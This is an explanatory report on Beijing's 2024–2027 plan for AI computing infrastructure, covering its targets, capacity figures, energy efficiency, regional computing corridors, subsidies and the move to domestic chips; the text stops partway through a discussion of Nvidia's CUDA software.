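# Beijing's Computing Power Infrastructure Plan, 2024 to 2027

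## What the plan is and what it set out to do

The Beijing Computing Power Infrastructure Construction Implementation Plan (2024–2027) is a municipal policy for building the data centers, chips and networks that artificial intelligence runs on. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology (the bureau), as the lead agency, issued it jointly with the Beijing Communications Administration on April 24, 2024. The plan sets targets for the amount of AI computing available to the city, the use of Chinese technology and energy efficiency. Tianjin, Hebei and Inner Mongolia are to host part of the computing that Beijing's companies use. The official Chinese text and the notice that put it into effect take up four pages of the *Beijing Industrial Yearbook 2025*.

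### Issuers and legal force

The bureau writes and carries out the city's industrial policy. Its own list of functions includes approving or recording investment projects in industry and information technology, coordinating the city's information infrastructure, making energy-saving policy for the sector and publishing statistics on it. The bureau therefore publishes figures that outsiders need to judge the targets it set. Land and electricity supply are not on the list, and the bureau has no authority outside the city.

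The Communications Administration oversees telecom companies and their networks. It also oversees data centers because China treats them as a telecom business that needs a license, as the law firm Zhong Lun explains in *A Legal Guide to the Internet Data Center Industry* (2023). The administration answers to both the city and the national Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and credits the leadership of both in its 2022 work report, *市通信管理局2022年度工作总结*.

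The plan's document number, 京经信发〔2024〕25号, belongs to the bureau's own 2024 series. The plan is an administrative normative document, which ranks below laws, regulations and government rules. The city's rules for filing such documents, *北京市行政规范性文件备案规定* (2016), bar departments from using them to reduce people's lawful rights or add to their duties. Reviewers also check whether a document unlawfully creates penalties, licenses, compulsory measures or fees. So the bureau cannot fine a data center merely because its efficiency falls short of a figure in the plan. It can pay subsidies, steer the project approvals it controls, and follow up with measures that have their own legal basis.

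Under the same rules, the lead department must file a joint document with the city government within 30 days of publication. The bureau was about a year late. The plan is missing from the Beijing Bureau of Justice's register for the month of issue, *2024年4月北京市人民政府备案登记的行政规范性文件目录* (2024), and appears as item 18 in the register for April 2025, *2025年4月北京市人民政府备案登记的行政规范性文件目录* (2025). The later register also lists fifteen other documents from the bureau's 2024 series, with numbers from 5 to 71, so the bureau seems to have cleared a backlog all at once. A department that files late receives a reminder, then public criticism and an order to correct. The rules do not make a late document void.

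In the official notice, the two issuers send the plan to "all relevant units" and ask them to carry it out conscientiously in light of actual conditions. They do not invite comments. The notice therefore does not support the South China Morning Post's description of the text as a draft, in Jiang's *Beijing to push subsidies for local firms to buy China-made chips*.

### Units and terms

Intelligent computing (智算) is the Chinese policy term for computing on graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips, which developers use to train and run AI models. Officials measure it in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). One PFLOPS (petaflop) is 10^15 operations per second, and one EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS. Chinese documents often shorten the units to P and E. In November 2025, the city reported more than 42,000 PFLOPS (42 EFLOPS) of accumulated capacity, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's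 *Beijing Builds Nearly 150,000 5G Base Stations, Ranking First Nationwide* (2025). The plan's target for that year was 45 EFLOPS.

An AI chip performs far more operations per second on low-precision numbers than on high-precision ones, so a count of operations means little unless the precision is given. *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）*, Shenzhen's comparable plan, sets targets of 25 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision (FP16) for intelligent computing and 14 EFLOPS at 32-bit precision for general-purpose computing. Beijing's plan gives no precision. Its target is also for the "scale of supply" (供给规模), which the plan does not define and which could include capacity outside the city.

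Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. *算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划*, the national ministries' action plan for computing infrastructure, gives this formula and normally applies it to a whole year. If the equipment uses 10 million kWh in a year and the data center as a whole uses 13.5 million, the PUE is 13.5 ÷ 10 = 1.35. The extra 3.5 million kWh goes to cooling, power conversion and other overhead, which would be zero at the ideal PUE of 1.0.

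### The situation in early 2024

The plan was intended to change the "small and scattered" (小、散) way intelligent computing centers were being built. Training a large model requires many AI chips to work on one job and constantly exchange results, so they need to be in a cluster, connected by one fast network. Ten separate centers of 1 EFLOPS each are therefore a poor substitute for a single 10 EFLOPS cluster.

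The city's previous program, *北京市数据中心统筹发展实施方案（2021-2023年）*, already aimed to close outdated data centers, merge scattered ones, retrofit wasteful ones and build new centers for AI. Small sites were clearly still a concern in 2024, but the new plan's complaint about them does not prove that the earlier program failed, because that program covered data centers of every kind.

Demand for computing came from the city's model developers. The Beijing Municipal Government cited the sector's "pressing requirements" for computing in its 2023 measures on artificial general intelligence. It proposed to meet them by partnering with cloud providers and building new facilities, including the Beijing AI Public Computing Power Center. It also proposed a single platform to manage computing from several clouds, an early form of the sharing platform in the 2024 plan.

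In October 2023 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's supply of advanced chips by tightening the export controls it had introduced a year earlier. The new rules covered Nvidia's A800 and H800, which the company had designed for Chinese customers to stay within the old limits. The plan does not mention the United States, but it includes subsidies for Chinese GPUs and a passage on supply chain security. Its timing is consistent with Jiang's reading of it as part of a scramble for computing under US restrictions.

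Beijing's plan cites two national plans as its basis. The first, an action plan for computing infrastructure that six ministries issued in October 2023, set a national target of more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025, 35% of it intelligent computing. That share is about 105 EFLOPS, so Beijing's 45 EFLOPS would be more than two fifths of it, if both figures count the same thing. Five bodies, including the National Data Bureau, issued the second in December 2023. It is a plan for a national computing network, under which designated hub regions were to receive over 60% of the country's new computing power by the end of 2025, as Xinhua reported in *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023). This second plan is part of a project known as "east data, west computing", which moves data processing from the crowded east to western regions.

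### Goals, tasks and supporting measures

The plan opens with general guidelines, including an unusually restrictive one that Beijing will, in principle, add no more general-purpose computing. Tianjin, Hebei, Inner Mongolia and the west will make up any shortfall. The plan then sets five goals.

1. Concentrate intelligent computing in large clusters.
2. Build with self-controllable (自主可控) technology, the official term for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers.
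3. Put the computing to use in industry and public services.
4. Run the centers on less energy.
5. Develop a complete industry around them, from chip production to data markets.

The six groups of tasks overlap with the goals without matching them one to one.

1. Develop self-controllable chips and software, test them, and build showcase centers with them.
2. Build large clusters, and a city platform for scheduling, which means sending a computing job to whichever connected center has suitable free capacity.
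3. Build a corridor of computing centers from Inner Mongolia through Hebei and Beijing to Tianjin, with fast direct links.
4. Retrofit existing data centers, convert them to intelligent computing, or guide them to move or close.
5. Promote the use of AI models in particular industries.
6. Keep the facilities secure and running.

Most of the plan's practical tools are in its supporting measures. The city offers to pay "a certain proportion" of the investment when companies buy self-controllable GPUs to provide computing services, or when data centers carry out energy retrofits. It also promises better use of computing vouchers, which help companies pay for AI computing. Energy saved at existing data centers is to meet the needs of new intelligent computing centers. Officials are also to coordinate chip supply and organize forums. The plan does not give subsidy rates, a total budget or a reporting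 schedule, and it does not name a department for each target.

The plan's numerical targets appear in both its goals and its tasks. In the table, a target is "firm" if the plan states the result outright, and "hedged" if the plan qualifies it or promises only an effort to reach it.

| Target | Deadline in the text | Operative wording | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 EFLOPS of intelligent computing supply | 2025 | 达到 45 EFLOPS ("reaches") | Firm |
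| Ability to build 100% self-controllable intelligent computing centers | 2027 | 具备 ("possesses") the ability | Firm |
| More than 200 model cases of AI use in industry | None | 超过 200 个 ("more than 200") | Firm |
| PUE of new and expanded intelligent computing centers: 1.25 | None | 一般不超过 1.25 ("generally not above") | Hedged |
| PUE of large advanced centers using over 30,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year: 1.15 | None | 一般不超过 1.15 ("generally not above") | Hedged |
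| PUE of every existing data center: 1.35 | End of plan period (2027) | 均不高于 1.35 ("all not above") | Firm |
| Exaflop-scale hubs in Haidian, Chaoyang, Yizhuang and western Beijing | None | 重点建设 ("focus on building") | Hedged |
| Two clusters of 10 EFLOPS each | None | 优先加快 ("give priority to speeding up") | Hedged |
| Very large regional clusters for models with trillions of parameters | None | 规划建设 ("plan and build") | Hedged |
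| Links between the city's main computing resources: bandwidth of 400G or more | None | 达到 400G 以上 ("reaches 400G or more") | Firm |
| Round-trip delay on those links: 1 millisecond | None | 控制在 1 毫秒以内 ("kept within") | Firm |
| Round-trip delay between key centers within 200 km of Beijing: 3 milliseconds | None | 推动实现 ("promote the achievement of") | Hedged |
| Round-trip delay from Beijing to Horinger and other western nodes: 5 milliseconds | None | 推动实现 ("promote the achievement of") | Hedged |
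| Showcase zero-carbon centers on 100% green power | None | 打造 ("create") | Firm, but no number of centers |

Only three of these targets have dates: the 45 EFLOPS, the ability to build fully self-controllable centers, and the PUE of 1.35 for existing data centers. The rest are presumably due by the end of 2027, when the plan ends. The plan also makes a weaker commitment, without a number, that the city will "strive" (力争) to have self-controllable computing meet the needs of large-model training by 2027. Meeting those needs is different from being able to build a center without foreign technology.

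The plan sets no capacity target for 2027. Under the plan, capacity after 2025 depends on the needs of AI models and on national policy. In January 2026, a bureau official gave a figure of 200,000 petaflops (200 EFLOPS) by 2027, according to CGTN's *Beijing targets 200,000 petaflops of computing capacity by 2027* (2026).

The bureau did not label its targets as binding (约束性) or expected (预期性), though Chinese planners often do. The city used both labels in its digital economy plan for 2026 to 2030, *北京市“十五五”时期数字经济发展规划*. In that plan, the PUE of existing data centers is a binding indicator with a deadline of 2030, three years later than in the 2024 plan.

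Later in 2024 the bureau clarified what counts as an "existing data center" in its retrofit scheme, *北京市存量数据中心优化工作方案（2024-2027年）*, which mainly covers data centers in operation that use at least 5 million kWh a year. In practice, the 1.35 target therefore applies to fewer data centers than the word "all" suggests.

### AI use in industry

The plan's third goal is to produce more than 200 "benchmark cases" (标杆案例) of industries using intelligent computing. The fields include city government, education, health care, manufacturing, finance, culture and energy. To reach this goal, the city would help companies develop models for particular industries, foster firms that provide models as a service, and subsidize computing through the vouchers. The target is ambitious by national standards. In the national action plan, the ministries ask for at least 30 such cases in each key field. They devote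 sections to six fields, and if those are the key ones, the target for the whole country would be at least 180.

It is hard to tell whether the target for benchmark cases has been met, because the text doesn't define a benchmark case or name a body to certify one. A trial in a single hospital department could count the same as a system that a whole bank relies on. A published list of the user, model and computing behind each case would resolve most of this uncertainty. The same project could also be counted toward two targets. Five days before the plan, the bureau issued an action plan for the software industry, also in the yearbook, with a 2027 target of about 20 internationally competitive software agents and industry models in ten fields.

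Later policies used other measures. The city's development and reform commission, the bureau and the science authorities set out uses of AI in fields from robotics to the power grid in the *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)*, translated by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In 2026 the bureau issued a plan for AI in industry with targets for 2028: 100 high-quality industrial datasets, 50 suppliers of AI solutions and 100 advanced industrial agents, according to Lu (2026), in *北京推动人工智能赋能工业互联网高质量发展*. These targets count products and suppliers, so they can't be added to a tally of benchmark cases, though some of the agents may well come from such cases.

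### Security of computing facilities

The sixth task is to protect computing centers and the systems that depend on them. Operators are to strengthen network defenses, classify data by sensitivity, and manage "important" and "core" data strictly. Important network equipment is to have two nodes and two routes, so that one broken cable or switch does not cut a center off. Much of this repeats the national action plan almost word for word, but Beijing's plan omits some of the more practical items, such as regular inspections, emergency plans and live backups of important systems.

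The plan sets no numerical target here, but the two-route rule is the easiest part to check because an inspector could count how many important centers have two physically separate connections. Reported outages and breaches would give a rougher measure. However, a second route would not protect against a fault inside the center. The city's scheduling platform also adds a risk, because it is meant to give users one login for many centers, and a failure or break-in there could affect all of them at once.

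Enforcement depends on other rules, since the plan cannot create new duties. One set of rules is the national Telecommunications Regulations, whose first article lists network and information security among their purposes, in AppInChina's translation of *中华人民共和国电信条例 (2016修订)* (2016). The Communications Administration has inspection experience. In its self-assessment for 2022, it reported checking 3,173 core and aggregation machine rooms around that year's Communist Party congress. The whole campaign, which also covered base stations and cables, found 6,867 hazards, all of which the administration said it had cleared. But that campaign was meant to protect telecom networks during one political event, two years before the plan, and AI clusters need the same attention all year.

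## Adding computing capacity and sharing it across the region

The plan's only dated capacity target was 45 EFLOPS of intelligent computing by 2025. Beijing says it had 60 EFLOPS at the end of that year, so it very probably met the target. Outsiders can't verify the total, though, because the city announced it without giving the numerical precision or listing the centers included.

### Checking a capacity figure

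A cluster's capacity is the number of its chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip at a stated precision. Nvidia rates its A100 chip at 312 teraflops (trillion operations per second) on 16-bit numbers (FP16), so the target of 45 EFLOPS (45 × 10^18 operations per second) would take about 144,000 of them. Huawei rated its first Ascend 910, from 2019, at 256 teraflops at the same precision, so the target would take about 176,000 of those. The A100 reaches only 19.5 teraflops on ordinary 32-bit numbers, so the target would take 2.3 million A100s at that precision. An auditor would therefore need to know the chip model, the number of working chips and the precision for every center.

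China's national computing totals can be very misleading when compared across different measures. *互联互通推动算力随需获取* (Huang, 2025), an Economic Daily article, puts the country's intelligent computing capacity at 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024 but does not state the numerical precision. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, puts it at 788 EFLOPS at FP16 in June 2025. Comparing the two figures would imply almost ninefold growth in six months.

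Other official figures rule that out. Xinhua Daily Telegraph reported a total of 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of March 2026 in *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). Xinhua reported in *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026) that this was 2.5 times the level a year earlier, which puts March 2025 at about 750 EFLOPS. Growth from 750 to 788 in the quarter after March 2025 is unremarkable, but the jump from 90 to 750 in the quarter before must be mostly a change of measure, probably from 32-bit to 16-bit operations.

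Beijing's capacity figures appear to be measured at 16-bit precision or lower. The city has a single cluster of 10 EFLOPS, which would need more than 500,000 Nvidia A100 chips at 32-bit precision but only about 32,000 at 16-bit. If the figures are 16-bit or lower, Beijing's share of national capacity is much smaller than a comparison with the older national targets suggests. The national total at the end of 2025 was 1,590 EFLOPS, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), and Beijing's 60 EFLOPS is less than 4% of that. CAICT put Shanghai's capacity at 100 EFLOPS as early as July 2025.

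### Beijing's totals from 2024 to 2027

Beijing added 38,000 PFLOPS of "intelligent computing" in 2025, and its total "computing power" had reached 60,000 PFLOPS by the end of the year. Li Hui, a deputy director of the bureau, gave these figures at a press conference, which Wang (2026) reported for the People's Daily in *北京数字经济增加值突破2.4万亿元*. *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026), on the city's English-language site, repeats both numbers.

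The change of wording matters because a total for all computing could include general-purpose machines, which the target excludes. Even if it does, older AI centers would need to supply only 7 EFLOPS on top of the year's additions to meet the target, and CAICT puts Beijing's intelligent computing at more than 33 EFLOPS at the end of 2024.

The city's figures are inconsistent. Adding 38 EFLOPS to the initial 33 gives 71, but the city reported 60. It also reported a total of 42 EFLOPS in late November, which is hard to reconcile with 60 at the end of December unless the November number was already months old. Operators may have retired old machines, or officials may have changed what they count. If the 2024 figure of 33 EFLOPS is correct, Beijing needed only 12 EFLOPS of new capacity to reach 45, less than a third of what it reported adding.

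| Date | EFLOPS | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | More than 33 | Reported | CAICT |
| November 2025 | More than 42 | Reported | Beijing Municipal Government |
| End of 2025 | 60 | Reported | Wang |
| End of 2026 | More than 130 | Goal | 中财网 |
| 2027 | About 200 | Goal | China Daily |

The goal for 2026 comes from two statements in July. Zhang Yuhang, a senior official at the bureau, spoke of adding more than 70,000 PFLOPS during the year, according to TMTPost's *北京经信局张宇航* (2026). Two weeks later, 中财网's *北京力争下半年新增智能算力5万P* (2026) reported that the bureau hoped to add 50,000 PFLOPS of that total in the second half and end the year above 130,000 PFLOPS (130 EFLOPS). These figures imply an increase of only about 20,000 PFLOPS in the first half. To reach 200 EFLOPS, the city would have to add another 70 EFLOPS in 2027.

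The bureau announced the 200 EFLOPS goal in January 2026 together with a "cross-regional computing supply system", according to a Xinhua report carried by China Daily. Zhang Jinrui, deputy director of the bureau's digital industry division, described large clusters in Hebei and Tianjin, and supply corridors to Inner Mongolia, Ningxia and Qinghai. Neither Xinhua nor CGTN reported whether the 200 EFLOPS includes capacity in these places. It probably does, since much of the expansion is to happen there. In that case the goal measures the capacity available to Beijing's users, and a cluster in Zhangjiakou could count toward both Beijing's total and Hebei's.

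### Clusters inside the city

The plan prioritized two clusters of 10 EFLOPS each, and Beijing has at least one of that size. Construction of the Beijing AI Public Computing Platform began on September 15, 2023. The platform opened with 3,500 PFLOPS in March 2024 and passed 10,000 PFLOPS (10 EFLOPS) in March 2025, according to Beijing Daily's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025). The initial capacity was running before the bureau issued the plan, so at most the later expansion can be attributed to the plan. The newspaper called the platform the largest single cluster in the city, so Beijing probably didn't have a second 10 EFLOPS cluster at that point. The city added enough capacity in 2025 for several clusters of that size, but the official totals are not broken down by cluster.

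A 10 EFLOPS cluster is large enough to train a leading model from a few years ago. CAICT cites an estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 A100s over 100 days. At 16-bit precision, those chips have a combined peak of 7.8 EFLOPS.

Newer sites are further out. In September 2026, China Mobile installed a Huawei system of about 1,000 linked chips at its campus in Changping, in the north of the city, according to Beijing Daily's *京北算力版图再扩容 约10万平方米算力中心明年开建* (2026). The company also has planning permission for a computing center of about 100,000 square meters there. It expects to break ground in early 2027 and bring the first capacity into use in 2028, too late to count toward any goal for 2027.

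### Subsidies and utilization

The city also subsidizes demand through its computing vouchers. At the January press conference, Zhang Jinrui said the vouchers had cut computing costs by more than 15% for nearly 100 companies. Zhang also gave the total paid since 2023, which Xinhua reported as over 700 million yuan (about $100 million) and CGTN as over 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion).

The lower figure is much more likely. If 700 million yuan covered 15% of the companies' computing bills, the bills came to about 4.7 billion yuan, or 47 million per company over three years. If the figure were 7 billion yuan, the average company would have spent about 470 million. A few large model developers might spend that much, but a hundred companies are unlikely to. A translator could also easily make this mistake, because Chinese counts large sums in units of 100 million (亿) and writes 700 million as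 "7亿".

The bureau's 2026 application guide for the vouchers, *算力券政策申报说明*, opens them to research institutes and to software, manufacturing and technology service companies registered in Beijing. Applicants choose one of four routes:

- research in areas such as robotics and AI for science;
- industrial AI projects, with a computing contract of at least 20 million yuan in this category;
- open-source projects;
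- models registered since the start of 2026.

The applicant must rent the computing power from a company with which it shares no owners, directors or profits. This makes it harder for related firms to collect subsidies on sham sales to each other. The computing power must also meet the plan's requirements, so the vouchers give the bureau some influence over which centers get customers. In the first half of 2026 the city and its districts coordinated their vouchers, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Value Added in Beijing's Digital Economy Sector Grows by 7.8 Percent* (2026).

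Zhang Jinrui credited the subsidies with raising the utilization of computing above 85%. The press reports do not define utilization, but it presumably means the share of capacity that customers have rented or are using. Huang quotes Zhao Gang, who heads a private research institute, as estimating that average occupancy nationwide is about 60%. CAICT found large differences between centers, and those built by local governments were often underused. It also cites centers above 80% in Ningbo and the small city of Lichuan. A rate of 85% is high but believable for Beijing, which has many model developers.

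The chips in a cluster that is 85% occupied do less than 85% of the work they are capable of, because during training they spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. CAICT measures efficiency by dividing the operations a training job performs by the theoretical maximum, and regards 40–50% as a good result. A cluster that is 85% occupied and runs at that efficiency delivers 34–43% of its rated capacity, so Beijing's 60 EFLOPS would provide about 20–26 EFLOPS of useful training.

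The subsidies may not have done much to fill the centers either. China's daily use of tokens, the units of text that models process, rose more than a thousandfold in the two years to March 2026, according to Xinhua, and demand on that scale could have been enough without vouchers.

### Dividing the work with the neighbors

The plan's regional corridor runs from Horinger and Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia through Zhangjiakou and Langfang in Hebei to Beijing and the Wuqing district of Tianjin. The plan would send Beijing's demand for AI computing first to these neighbors and the west, where land and renewable power are easier to find. The city would keep the model developers and some large computing clusters.

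The bureau can't order anyone to build in these places, so the neighbors have to want the business. Tianjin clearly does, since its own computing plan, reprinted by Laoyaoba, assigns Wuqing to take Beijing's overflow. But Tianjin's 2026 target for the whole city is just over 10 EFLOPS, about the size of one Beijing cluster, so most of the outside capacity will have to come from elsewhere. Beijing Daily's *北京要把算力中心“搬上天”* (2026) reports that the data center company Range Intelligent has opened four AI data centers in Langfang, one of them with a capacity of 200 megawatts. CAICT lists several projects in Inner Mongolia, including a China Mobile center in Hohhot with more than 10,000 AI chips and projects by China Telecom and ByteDance's cloud business.

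A model can be trained far from its developer, who sends the data once to a cluster that then works for weeks, so a few extra milliseconds of delay make no difference. Splitting a single training job between distant clusters is harder, because the chips must exchange results constantly. CAICT describes a China Unicom trial that spread one job over 300 km and kept more than 95% of the efficiency of a single cluster. In a second report, *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* (2026), it cautions that such training is still limited to short-distance trials, because the dedicated networks are complex and expensive. For now, it is safer to run the whole job in one place.

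Services that answer users in real time are more sensitive to delay. CAICT puts the acceptable delay at about 50 milliseconds for chatbots and customer service, 100 for spoken conversation with robots and 200 for generating images. A round trip of 5 milliseconds to Inner Mongolia would use a tenth of the chatbot's limit. With a good link, many real-time services could therefore run far from their users. Proximity matters most for machines that react to their surroundings, or for software that calls a model many times in a row.

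In September 2026 the city renamed the regional scheme the "Galaxy" computing corridor (银河算廊) in its digital economy plan for 2026 to 2030. Very large clusters are planned for Yanqing and Changping in Beijing, Wuqing in Tianjin, Zhangjiakou and Langfang in Hebei, and for Inner Mongolia and Shanxi, which is new to the scheme. Beijing Daily lists three groups of sites within Beijing: Yanqing–Mentougou–Fangshan, Changping–Haidian and Yizhuang–Tongzhou. The list omits Chaoyang, one of the hubs in the 2024 plan, but it is not exhaustive.

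The corridor keeps the 2024 plan's maximum delays of 1 millisecond within Beijing, 3 in the surrounding area and 5 to the west. The 2024 limits were for round trips, but the new text does not specify this. If the new limits are for one-way delays, they are half as strict.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows at most 100 km of cable. Horinger is roughly 390 km from Beijing in a straight line, and a 5-millisecond round trip is possible only if the cable is shorter than 500 km and the equipment along it adds almost no delay. Older cables often take detours, and *我国算力产业迎来绿色、协同、全链条升级* (CCTV News, 2026) shows workers in Henan laying a more direct one for this reason. Ningxia and Qinghai, which the bureau added in January, are at least about 900 km away, too far for a 5-millisecond round trip on any cable, but data centers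 there can still train models.

### How centers pool their capacity

A company in Beijing can rent a cluster in Zhangjiakou by signing a contract with its owner. Pooling is meant to let the company use any center with spare capacity, without negotiating a separate contract each time. CAICT describes the process, which has six steps.

1. The provider registers its machines with a platform, giving their type, performance, location and status. The platform checks that the entry is genuine and not a duplicate.
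2. The platform gives each resource an identifier in a common format, which can point to anything from a whole data center to a single chip.
3. The user describes the job, including the chips, memory and software it needs. The platform compares this with the registered resources and finds a match.
4. The network carries the program and its data to the chosen center.
5. The center runs the job, reports its progress and returns the result.
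6. The center meters the use, typically in card-hours (one AI chip for one hour), and the platform settles the payment between user and provider.

The fourth step is often the slowest. Moving 1 petabyte of training data over a 400-gigabit link, the speed in the plan, takes about five and a half hours if nothing else is using the link. Over a 10-gigabit line it takes more than nine days. Some owners also don't want their data to leave the premises.

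The bureau has proposed a draft city standard, *人工智能算力中心建设规范*, that would require new AI computing centers to use common identifiers, meter what customers use and offer an interface for scheduling across the national hub regions. It only recommends that centers record capacity separately for each numerical precision and schedule jobs across chips from different makers. Requiring the separate capacity records would remove much of the doubt about the city's capacity totals.

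### Beijing's platform and what hinders sharing

The city's platform is meant to schedule jobs under a single login, provide computing services and handle payment. It is to gather capacity from the whole region and the west and offer it cheaply to model developers and research institutes. Under the plan, these functions were to improve gradually by 2025.

There is little sign of large-scale scheduling. At the end of 2025, CAICT described Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei as one of several regions running technical trials of connection, trading and settlement. Beijing's September 2026 plan still lists a scheduling hub as something to build. Figures are available for platforms elsewhere. Shanghai's offered more than 18,000 PFLOPS by July 2025, some of it from Xinjiang and Hunan, and Wuxi's had served 17 companies for 24 million yuan, according to CAICT. Judging Beijing's platform the same way would require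 the number of outside providers on it, the capacity they offer and the card-hours they sell through it.

The connection to national systems is also incomplete. In CAICT's design, a national platform issues the identifiers, and regional platforms such as Beijing's collect local capacity and report it to the national one. By December 2025 the national platform had connected 136 providers with 117 EFLOPS, about 7% of the country's intelligent computing. A separate national platform, which monitors capacity and brings buyers and sellers together, linked its first ten provincial platforms in August 2025. Beijing, Tianjin, Hebei and Inner Mongolia were not among them, according to *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025). The organizers aimed to connect 20 by the end of 2025 and all 31 by 2028.

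By September 2026, national monitoring and scheduling systems covered about 60% of China's intelligent computing. But CCTV News reported that arrangements for using it across provincial borders were still inadequate and that many centers remained "islands".

Sharing computing capacity is partly a technical problem. According to CAICT, China has more than 7,000 computing providers, with different chips, software and interfaces. A program written for one maker's chips may need weeks of adaptation before it runs well on another's. Cao Zhennan, who helps run the national network of supercomputing centers, expects the commercial side to be harder. In the China Securities Journal's *算得快更要用得好 全国一体化算力网建设提速* (2025), Cao says the centers have different owners, operators and business models.

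Providers also have reasons not to join a public platform. Centers that are already full gain nothing from it, and those with spare capacity may not want their customers to compare prices. China Mobile and China Telecom run their own scheduling platforms and would rather have other providers join those. If 85% of Beijing's 60 EFLOPS is in use, only about 9 EFLOPS is left to share, spread over many sites, so most of the platform's capacity would have to come from outside the city.

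## Moving to domestic AI chips

The plan calls for Beijing to be able to build AI computing centers entirely from self-controllable hardware and software by 2027. Chinese companies already sell the main parts, so the city can probably build such a center now. The plan also requires that the center be able to train a model as good as the world's best, and whether it could is much less clear. The city's capacity totals cannot be used to judge progress because they do not separate Chinese chips from foreign ones.

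### Two readings of the 2027 goal

Under the official text, Beijing is to make its AI computing infrastructure 全栈自主可控 ("self-controllable across the full stack", from chips to software) and to have the ability (能力) to build centers that are 100% self-controllable. Reuters' *Beijing city to subsidise domestic AI chips, targets self-reliance by 2027* (2024) gave the target as 100% self-reliance in hardware and software. At least one Chinese brokerage mentioned only the ability to build such centers.

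If the plan only requires the ability to use domestic technology, the city could show this with one large center that uses Chinese chips, networking and software, even if every other center ran on Nvidia. If it requires all chips in use to be domestic, the city would need an inventory of every center, and a single Nvidia cluster would mean it had missed the target.

The rest of the plan fits the ability reading better. The bureau asks new and expanded centers to become more self-controllable "gradually" (逐步), but only encourages them to choose secure and reliable products. It sets no date for removing foreign chips. The ability is still hard to achieve, because the same sentence requires centers that can train and run models comparable to the international leaders, so a showcase that handles only small models would not be enough.

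Other governments have set targets that are easier to check because they specify a share of domestic chips. Shanghai is aiming for more than 70% by 2027 and Guiyang, a data center hub in the southwest, for 90%, according to *China's cities outpace Beijing in AI chip race*, Levi Li's summary of a Nikkei Asia report. The Tianjin government's *天津市算力产业发展实施方案(2024—2026年)* sets a target of more than 60% by 2026. Under a draft national plan, a $295 billion data center network would use 80% Chinese chips, James (2026) reported in June in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*.

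| Place | Target | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Ability to build 100% self-controllable centers | 2027 | The plan |
| Shanghai | More than 70% domestic chips | 2027 | Levi Li |
| Guiyang | 90% domestic chips | Not given | Levi Li |
| Tianjin | More than 60% domestic chips | 2026 | Tianjin government |
| National network (draft) | 80% domestic chips | 2028 (projected) | James |

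Nikkei also said Beijing had a 100% target, according to Zhong in Hong Kong's *The Standard*. That puts Beijing first in a ranking of cities, but it may not belong there because the other cities' targets are for chips in use.

Tianjin has set a target for the share of Chinese chips in its computing centers, but the city does not say whether it will measure that share by number of chips or by computing capacity. Suppose a center has 60 of Huawei's first Ascend 910 chips and 40 Nvidia A100s. Chinese chips make up 60% of the total by number, but only 55% of the capacity at 16-bit precision, because an Ascend 910 is slower than an A100.

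### Subsidies for buyers

The plan did not set how much of their investment buyers of self-controllable GPUs would get back. The bureau's guide to its 2024 industrial development fund lists the use of domestic chips in AI computing centers as something the fund supports, but leaves rates and conditions to later notices. The guide also gives no budget for the chip support and names no recipients, so it is hard to tell how much the city's offer has changed what companies buy.

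The best-documented scheme is a local one in Yizhuang, a development zone in southeast Beijing. In 2025 the zone said it would build an AI industry worth 80 billion yuan ($11 billion) by the end of the year using only Chinese chips, operating systems and software frameworks, according to The Star's *Beijing pours tens of millions of dollars into fostering Nvidia-free AI ecosystem*. It also planned two clusters of tens of thousands of chips each.

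Cloud companies in Yizhuang can recover up to 10% of what they spend on servers with Chinese AI chips. The terms are in the zone's *经开区2025年国产算力底座专项奖励办事指南*, its application guide for 2025:

- The company must install the servers in the zone and use only Chinese AI chips for the service.
- It must have at least five customers, and be independent of either the server supplier or the customers.
- It must have signed both the purchase and the service contracts in 2024.
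- It can receive at most 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) a year.
- It must not have received a municipal subsidy for buying domestic chips.

The last condition suggests that the city's own purchase support was available by then, or that the zone expected it to be.

A company reaches the cap once it has spent 100 million yuan. The award covers only 1% of a 1 billion yuan purchase, so it matters far more to a small provider than to the builder of a large cluster. The zone took applications for the 2024 contracts in November 2025, at least ten months after the companies signed them. Buyers who knew about the policy could count on some money later but had to finance the servers themselves.

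Yizhuang is more generous to companies that rent computing. Its vouchers cover up to 30% of the bill, with a cap of 20 million yuan per company and a total of 100 million yuan a year, according to *经开区2025年下半年“算力券”办事指南*, the zone's guide for the second half of 2025. The annual total would cover five companies if each received the maximum. China Daily's *Beijing E-Town's 'AI 20 Policies' ignite industrial innovation* (2025) reports that one recipient, Beijing Xinyun Xinwang Data Technology, saved about 21% on GPU computing.

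The eligibility conditions for these vouchers do not require Chinese chips, so a center full of Nvidia chips could still attract subsidized customers. This weakens the purchase award's incentive. The zone kept the same voucher rate and caps in its guide for the first half of 2026.

### Why Nvidia's chips are hard to replace

Most AI developers have built their programs on CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its GPUs. Common operations often carry over to another chip if its maker supplies equivalent software. Routines that engineers have tuned by hand for Nvidia's hardware are harder to move, because someone has to rewrite them, check that the results still match and then recover the lost speed. Developers have to repeat some of this work for each Chinese chip because the designs differ.

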